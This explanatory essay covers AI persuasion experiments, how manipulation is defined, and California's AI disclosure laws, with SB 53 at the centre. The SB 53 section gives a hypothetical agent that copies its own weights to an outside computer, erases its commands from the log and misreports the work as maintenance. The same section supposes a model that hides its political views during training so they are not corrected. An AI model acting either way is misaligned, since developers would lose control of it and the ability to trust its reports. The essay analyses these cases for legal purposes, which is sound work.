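Training mattered more than size. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that probably differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind the most, and always sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. So a rule covering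 only the 5 to 15 largest developers would not apply to a campaign that trained its own small model to persuade people.

With every technique combined, the estimated effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among people who had started out opposed.

For their *Nature* paper, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump about two months before the 2024 election. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that likely Trump voters who talked with the Harris chatbot warmed to her by 3.9 points out of 100, while the Trump chatbot gained him only 1.51 points among likely Harris voters. The researchers also ran the experiment in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), where opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary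 in the same issue of *Nature*, that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

In the United States, these shifts seldom changed how people planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, and had agreed to take part. A real campaign would first have to get voters to talk with its chatbot.

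Newer experiments compared AI with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues and prepare. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. In another test, professional fundraisers and Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude raised it by about 21 pence.

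Five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation in spring would therefore do little for a candidate in November, but a chatbot that people consult every day could keep renewing its influence.

### Persuasion by volume

AI beat the debaters mainly by making more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. *Just the Facts* (2026) similarly found that chatbots told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories much less. None of the other changes to the conversation made a credible difference.

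The models' factual claims were often wrong, so their reliance on facts to persuade people is less reassuring than it seems. In the 2025 British experiments, a language model whose fact-checking the researchers had validated against professional fact-checkers rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the model was told to concentrate on facts and 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of techniques, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate. David Rand, an author of both 2025 papers, told Science News that a model asked for enough facts will eventually run out of good ones.

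The false claims were probably a side effect and not the source of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Falsehoods did not reduce persuasion either. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) likewise found that assistants were no more persuasive when they argued for true answers than for false ones.

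A law that forced campaign chatbots to be accurate might therefore leave them about as persuasive as before, as long as they could find enough true claims. Limiting the length and speed of their messages would make them less persuasive whatever they said, and an official could enforce the limit by measuring and timing the messages. Under American law, such a limit might count as content-neutral if it covered all chatbots, but it would then also slow down answers to people asking for medical information. Limiting only political conversations would make the rule content-based.

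### Why chatbots for right-leaning candidates were less accurate

Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to stick to the facts, and most of the claims were accurate. But in all three countries, chatbots arguing for the candidate on the right (Trump, Pierre Poilievre and Karol Nawrocki) made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for the candidate on the left or center (Harris, Mark Carney and Rafał Trzaskowski).

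The fact-checker may have been biased. It was an AI model, and other tests have found that models apply different standards to left-leaning and right-leaning evidence. The researchers had validated it against professional fact-checkers, whom many conservatives also distrust. However, Waldron reports that politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the difference. That makes a biased checker a less likely explanation, although people who know little about a subject can all make the same mistake.

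If the difference is real, it could have several causes. Gordon Pennycook, a senior author, compares it to the finding in many studies of social media that right-leaning users share more false claims than left-leaning users. A model that learned from such text might repeat its errors when asked to argue for the right. Post-training may also make models worse at arguing for conservatives. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations about feminism, found that a model's persuasiveness depended on which side it argued. The model moved people toward the view that feminism has "not gone far enough" even without instructions to persuade them. The researchers suspect that a model argues more coherently for positions it already leans toward. Finally, these particular candidates' campaigns may have relied more on false claims.

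The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. Vargiu and Nai attribute the result to "imbalances in what the models 'know'," which could fit any of them. Three pairs of candidates are also too few to draw conclusions about the right in general. A useful next test would be to give each chatbot a briefing written by its own side and checked by both. If the difference disappeared, the cause would be the model's knowledge rather than the position it was defending.

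### When a neutral rule burdens one side more

Suppose a state fines any campaign whose chatbot makes inaccurate claims more than 20% of the time, and tests find a rate of 15% for the left's chatbot and 25% for the right's. (These figures are invented.) The state would fine only the right's campaign, even though the law doesn't mention any party.

One answer is that the law is still neutral. A speed limit doesn't discriminate against people who drive fast, and the right's campaign can avoid the fine by fixing its chatbot. *McCullen*, the ruling on buffer zones around abortion clinics, supports this view. If unequal effects were enough to strike down a rule, a party could defeat any law against fraud by committing more fraud than its rivals.

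The other answer is that measuring accuracy, unlike measuring speed, takes judgment. Somebody has to choose which claims to count, and different checkers could call a statement such as "crime is out of control" an exaggeration, an opinion or a falsehood. A company worried about fines under the rule might also find it cheaper to have its model refuse to argue for right-leaning candidates than to make those arguments more accurate. Voters would then be able to get fluent arguments from the model for only one party. A legislature that knew the test results might even have chosen the 20% limit to bring this about.

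Each political side would have to argue against its usual position. Conservatives who say unequal hiring rates do not prove discrimination would be citing unequal fines as proof of bias, and progressives who treat a low selection ratio as evidence against an employer would be dismissing a similar disparity in fines.

The first answer is the better account of viewpoint discrimination. Unequal fines should prompt a court to look for a hidden motive or a biased checker, but without either, they don't show that the state took a side. The law would still fail, because it would be a content-based rule on political speech that doesn't require a victim, an injury or a guilty state of mind. That is roughly why the Supreme Court struck down the Stolen Valor Act in *Alvarez*. The uneven effect also makes any mistake more harmful, because a checker who is slightly too strict would silence mostly one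 party.

Accusations of bias can reduce a chatbot's influence without any law. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. A short warning that the model was biased against the person's own party weakened the correction by 28%. Such a warning is a form of counterspeech, but here it made accurate corrections less persuasive, so people who distrust a chatbot may also reject what it gets right.

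### The line between persuasion and manipulation

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), one of the leading philosophical accounts, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. It doesn't have to involve a lie, and a person who discovers it typically feels used. The European Commission's guidelines similarly describe manipulation as mostly covert and often aimed at psychological weaknesses or biases.

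This account fits the two earlier examples, because the companion app hid that it was waiting for the user's worst evening, while the party's chatbot disclosed which side it was promoting. It also suits a legislature that wants to stay out of politics, since an official can check whether a method was hidden without judging whether the opinion was right.

Michael Klenk objects that manipulation can happen in the open. Suppose a companion chatbot tells a teenager who wants to go to bed, "If you leave, I'll be alone all night." The teenager knows the message is meant to keep them there, but feels guilty and stays. Most people would call this manipulation. Klenk proposes that manipulators are careless in the sense that they choose whatever method works, without caring whether it helps the other person see good reasons.

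The experiments partly support the objection. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect. A label therefore removes the secrecy but may leave the influence almost intact. Whether that influence is objectionable depends on why it works, and the 2026 experiments could not determine whether people were weighing the claims or just taking a long list as a sign of a strong case.

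Klenk's definition fits one of the models in those experiments well. A system that always sends the reply most likely to change someone's mind, whether or not it is true or relevant, is careless in his sense even if every claim it makes is true. A speechwriter who chooses lines because they did well in a poll is careless in the same sense, so a ban based on Klenk's definition would make officials judge the motives behind most political advertising. Klenk may describe manipulation more accurately, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition would make a safer law.

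### Rules that start from a specific injury

American legislatures have mostly avoided the problem by naming the harm they want to prevent. In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione's first bill would have banned manipulative techniques in nearly the same words as Article 5. Texas instead passed a law that forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime.

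Under that clause, nobody has to decide whether a voter's judgment was impaired. The party's chatbot is legal however persuasive it is. The companion app that sells the €4,000 program is also legal, unless the sale is itself a crime. Texas would have to use consumer-protection law against the app.

The word "encourage" in the clause still raises a free-speech problem. States may punish incitement, but the First Amendment protects general praise of lawbreaking. If an environmental group's chatbot urged users to block a pipeline road someday, it would be encouraging a crime but also taking part in a long tradition of civil disobedience. An attorney general could pursue that group and ignore a chatbot that urged people to defy gun laws. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on encouraging illegal immigration by reading it to cover only deliberately soliciting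 or assisting specific unlawful acts. Texas courts could read this clause the same way.

Encouraging suicide is a harder case. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled on the prosecution of William Melchert-Dinkel, a former nurse who pretended to be suicidal online and urged people to kill themselves. The court struck down the state's bans on "encouraging" and "advising" suicide because they could cover general discussion of suicide, but it upheld the ban on assisting. A state has a better argument against a company whose chatbot gives a particular user a suicide method than against one whose chatbot produces arguments for legalizing assisted dying.

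Several states have also passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, partly in response to deaths like the one behind the *Garcia* suit. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer these chatbots to have a protocol for keeping them from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human. Colorado's House Bill 26-1263, the chatbot safety law covered by the attorney general's draft rules, has a similar focus.

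The reminder is easy to defend as a factual disclosure, since nobody disputes that a chatbot is software. The protocols are probably content-based, because they require a company to monitor what its chatbot says about one subject. They could also affect some political speech, since a cautious company might block every conversation about suicide, including a student's questions about a ballot measure on assisted dying. A legislature could reduce that risk by limiting the duty to conversations in which users show signs that they may hurt themselves. Officials would then look for a person in danger, and the chatbot could still argue either side of the ballot measure.

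## California's disclosure laws: when reporting on safety forces a company to take a position

Reminding users that a chatbot is software burdens a company very little, but California has passed three laws that require technology companies to disclose much more. These laws raise a free-speech problem because the First Amendment restricts compelled speech, even though none of them dictates what a platform must remove or what a model must say.

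| | AB 587 (2022) | AB 2013 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Social media companies with at least $100 million in yearly revenue | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use | Developers of the largest models, with most duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Main subject | Handling of six kinds of content | Training data | Catastrophic risks |
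| Who gets the information | The public and the attorney general | The public | The public and the state's emergency office |
| Status in early December 2026 | Rules on the six kinds of content permanently blocked | In force, appeal pending | In force |

### AB 587 and the state's list of controversies

Assembly Bill 587 required large social media companies to post their terms of service and send the attorney general a report twice a year. The report had to state whether the company's terms defined hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference, and include any definitions. Legislators later added the distribution of controlled substances to the list. For each category, the company also had to count the posts it flagged, the posts it removed or demoted, the views those posts received, and the appeals users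 won. A company that omitted or misrepresented material information could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day.

X Corp., which owns X (formerly Twitter), sued in September 2023. The trial judge refused to block the law. He applied the lenient *Zauderer* test for factual commercial disclosures, reasoning that companies only had to identify their existing policies.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed him a year later. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) wrote for a unanimous panel that the reports were not commercial speech, because they were not advertisements and did more than describe the service. A company had to "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State," and in doing so reveal its views on subjects that bitterly divide the public.

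California replied that the law was only a transparency measure. Smith asked, "Transparency into what?" His examples included whether a company considers a post quoting campus protesters to be hate speech, and whether it considers posts about election fraud to be misinformation. He did not think the answers counted as commercial speech just because they might help users choose a platform. Some users would also like to know the political affiliations of a platform's managers, and Smith thought a law requiring companies to disclose those would obviously not be regulating commercial speech.

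He therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the law could survive it. He suggested two narrower options, without promising that either would be constitutional: a company could report whether it moderates a category without defining that category, or publish a sample of the posts it had removed.

The law's text did not favor any opinion. A company could treat claims of election fraud as misinformation, treat them as ordinary debate, or have no policy. X argued that the law discriminated by viewpoint anyway, but Smith didn't need to decide that. He objected that a company could not complete the report without taking a position in the debate. Even answering "we have no definition" would bring complaints that the company moderates too little.

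The ruling is less convincing for a company that has already published its definition of hate speech, since sending the state a copy reveals nothing new. The settlement partly reflects this. In early 2025, California conceded that the rules on the six categories violate the First Amendment and agreed to pay X $345,576, while X dropped its challenge to the rest of the law, according to a post on Eric Goldman's blog, *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the trial court entered its final judgment that March. Companies must still publish their terms and tell the state about changes twice a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *California social media law that drew X ire is partially dismissed*. The state therefore still sees any definition of hate speech in those terms, but it can no longer choose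 the categories or demand an accounting for each one.

### AB 2013 and the ingredients of a model

Assembly Bill 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires a developer to post a "high-level summary" of the data it used to train its model. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, roughly how much there is, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or data generated by another AI system.

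xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and posted a limited summary the next day, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without payment, compels speech and is too vague. On speech, xAI said that California was indirectly trying to influence the viewpoints its models express by targeting the data that goes into them.

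Judge Jesus Bernal refused to issue a preliminary injunction against California's AI training-data disclosure law on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his order. xAI had relied on a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases," but the phrase came from a labor federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. Bernal saw nothing political in a consumer wanting to know whether a model was trained on medical or scientific data. He accepted that some people would use the summaries to avoid models they suspect of political bias, and thought they were entitled to do so.

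He concluded that the law probably regulates commercial speech, because it gives people information about a product they may decide to use. He applied the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980) rather than *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, the state must show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning under that test but had not shown that it was likely to win.

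xAI's other claims failed for lack of detail. It argued that datasets can be trade secrets but did not allege that its own were unusual. It also claimed that the word "dataset" was unclear, yet used the word throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

California's victory is therefore fragile, because a court could still find that high-level summaries do little for consumers. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic complied without suing, and describes their summaries as general, especially OpenAI's. If the attorney general accepts such summaries, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces it to reveal any secrets, but California will find it harder to show that consumers learn anything useful.

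xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom," according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026, and had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

On appeal, xAI compares AB 2013 to AB 587. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and 28 scholars and groups answer that a training-data summary is more like a list of ingredients. The state neither names a controversial subject nor supplies the wording. They add that xAI's own lawyer compared training data to ingredients at a hearing on the trade-secret claim.

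The comparison works for most of the twelve topics. xAI objects in particular to two of them, which require a developer to explain how its data serve the system's intended purpose and why it "cleaned" the data. Cleaning can mean deleting duplicates or deleting websites that the developer considers hateful, so the reasons for it can be more controversial than Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology suggests. A developer who said it removed websites because they were hateful would be disclosing a judgment much like the ones in the AB 587 reports. But California doesn't ask AI developers about hate, and they can describe their purpose in their own words.

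### SB 53 and a model that deceives its developer

Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it responds if one does, how it uses outside evaluators and how it secures model weights. It must follow that framework and, when it releases a new model, publish a summary of its risk assessments. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

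The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
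- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information available in much the same form from a source other than this kind of AI model. It also excludes much harmful speech. If a chatbot persuaded thousands of people to refuse a vaccine and 60 of them died, that would not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the chatbot would have done none of the three things the definition lists.

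Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. One kind of incident is a model using "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

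For example, a developer might let a coding agent work on its servers and require it to log every command. The agent copies its own weights to an outside computer, deletes the commands it used from the log and reports that it did routine maintenance. A Republican and a Democrat who compared the agent's report with the server's records should reach the same conclusion.

If a chatbot tells a million users that the losing candidate won an election, its developer has nothing to report under SB 53, because the chatbot has misled voters about an election rather than its developer about how it is being controlled. The facts relevant to SB 53 are in the developer's own records. By contrast, the Federal Trade Commission's proposal depends on what customers believe a chatbot's aims are, and California's deepfake laws depended on what viewers would believe was authentic. Officials applying those rules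 may have to decide what is true or misleading in a political dispute.

A harder case is a model that hides its political opinions during training so that its developer won't change them. This deceives the developer and could well count as subverting the developer's controls. But whether the model was hiding socialist or nationalist views, the developer would have to report the incident only if it showed a greater risk of something like a weapon or a cyberattack.

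Applying the definition still takes judgment. The law does not define "deceptive techniques," and engineers may disagree about whether a false log entry was deception or an ordinary error, or about how much the risk increased. The developer is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies, and has an obvious reason to call it a glitch. The definition could therefore miss real incidents, but that would reflect weak enforcement rather than political bias.

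### Whether the choice of risks is neutral

California's legislators chose to cover weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control in SB 53, but not biased hiring, lost jobs or election falsehoods. That was a policy judgment, and someone who thinks discrimination is the main danger of AI, or that loss of control is science fiction, could say the state endorsed a view they reject. But legislators make the same kind of judgment whenever they decide what to regulate first, such as elevators before ladders, and a company can obey an elevator code without agreeing that it is worth the money.

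Unlike an elevator safety code, SB 53 requires developers to publish. Even a developer that thinks AI will never escape human control must publish a document about how it manages that risk.

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes several rulings that a challenger could use. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products pose to children, because it required businesses to "opine on" the danger of harmful content. Courts have also struck down required cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientific disagreement made the warnings controversial. Scientists also disagree about whether AI could escape human control. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are warier of disclosures that imply a product is harmful than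 of ones that only explain how it works. If they are right, SB 53 is more vulnerable to a challenge than AB 2013.

A newer ruling supports the same conclusion. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. An assessment of catastrophic risk looks more like the reports the court blocked than the ones it allowed.

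California has a decent answer to the cancer-warning cases, because those warnings made businesses repeat the state's conclusion. Under SB 53, the developer sets its own thresholds, picks its own tests and can write that it considers the danger remote. California can answer the case about children by arguing that it concerned harmful content, while SB 53 mostly concerns what a model does or helps someone do. That distinction is less clear for weapons, because a model helps someone build a weapon by producing text.

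The incident reports are easier to defend than the frameworks because they describe events, much like accident reports, and are exempt from the state's public records law. Bernal relied partly on *Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit accepted an Oregon law that made drug manufacturers report information to a state agency. According to PPC Land, he read it to mean that a law requiring disclosure directly to the public generally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. A report to an agency may therefore face a less strict test, although sending AB 587's reports to an official did not protect them in court.

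Scholars disagree about how much of this doctrine should survive. Sokhansanj warns that if courts accept xAI's narrow reading of *Zauderer*, they will cast doubt on SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act, as well as on ordinary financial, environmental and health disclosures. Mei traces the problem to the 1970s, when the Supreme Court began to favor a speaker's editorial control over the public's access to information. A disclosure law is an intrusion if editorial control comes first, but it serves the First Amendment if access does. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, a free-speech organization that nonetheless took the state's side, holds a position close to the second view. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed test when a law helps accurate information about a product reach the public.

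Mei writes mainly about social media platforms, whose moderation rules are editorial decisions. A test of whether a model will help with nerve gas is harder to see as one. xAI also published its own frontier AI framework on December 30, 2025, which Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites in its brief.

SB 53 bars developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models, a rule that could be used against opinions. If a chief executive says in an interview that the company's models pose no such risk, an attorney general who disagrees could open an investigation. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, which should protect honest opinions. But the attorney general makes the first judgment about what was reasonable, and unlike fraud law, the rule does not require a victim. A court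 could avoid most of this danger by limiting the rule to statements of fact, such as a company's false claim that it ran a test.

### One company answers all three

If a company owns a social network and has trained one of the largest chatbots, its compliance officer has to fill out three forms.

AB 587, as legislators wrote it, required a social media company to report its definition of misinformation and how many posts it flagged under that heading. Suppose the company's users are fighting over whether closing schools during the pandemic did more harm than good. If the company defines misinformation as anything that contradicts public health agencies, some users will be furious, and others will be if it reports that it has no definition. Nobody can check whether the definition is correct, because it is an opinion. Since the settlement, the company only has to submit its terms of service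 as it wrote them.

Under AB 2013, she lists public web pages, licensed news archives and posts from the company's own network, with dates and approximate amounts. Readers may think the archives lean left or right, but that doesn't affect whether the list is accurate. The only awkward part is explaining how the data was cleaned. She can easily write that the company removed duplicates and spam, but "we removed extremist websites" will start an argument about who counts as an extremist.

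For SB 53, she describes how the company tests whether its chatbot could help someone with biological weapons. Two groups of volunteers plan harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. One group uses the chatbot, the other uses only a search engine, and biologists compare how far they get. If the chatbot group does twice as well, the company delays the release and adds safeguards. Experts could call the test too weak or the threshold arbitrary, and the company has implied that the danger is worth testing for. But it hasn't taken a side in any dispute among its users, and an official can check whether it ran the test and acted on the result.

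### Publishing a test and waiting for permission

The company could release its chatbot as soon as it had published the required documents, even if state officials thought the biology test was poor. Under a licensing law, it would have to wait until an official approved the release.

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, in which the government stops speech before anyone hears it. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the Nixon administration stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take from that case a standard of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, which speculative risks from AI would rarely meet.

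Mark and Scher think that licensing a model's release would face an easier standard, even if the First Amendment covers the model. Courts allow licensing of speech if the rules for approval are clear, the decision comes promptly, the applicant can go to a judge and the government has to justify a refusal. A content-neutral licensing system that governs only the time, place and manner of speech does not need all those safeguards. Mark and Scher argue that safety tests could qualify as content-neutral because they look for dangerous conduct, such as a model scheming or seeking power.

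Mark and Scher also give the best objection to their own view. A language model acts almost entirely by producing text, so a limit on what it may do can become a limit on what it may say. Training also has side effects. In one experiment they cite, models trained to write insecure code sometimes became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. A developer that retrained its model to pass a weapons test might unintentionally change the model's political answers. Mark and Scher expect better understanding of models to reduce this problem, but a court would have to rule on the models that exist.

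Even if a judge found the tests content-based, the government could still win on the most serious risks. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government bar an American group from training designated terrorist organizations, even in peaceful conflict resolution. The government would have an easier case than that on help with biological weapons, but probably a harder one on loss of control, because that risk is more speculative.

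Licensing also lets officials retaliate through delay, which SB 53 does not. A licensing office can punish a developer for criticizing the governor by taking longer to approve its next model. The developer may lose more from the delay than from any fine, even if a judge eventually rules in its favor. A short deadline would help, and so would a narrow standard. An office that may refuse a license only if a model gives expert-level help with a weapon has little room to punish political views. If the office may also refuse a license because a model would harm "public discourse," it can decide which opinions the model may express before the public hears them.
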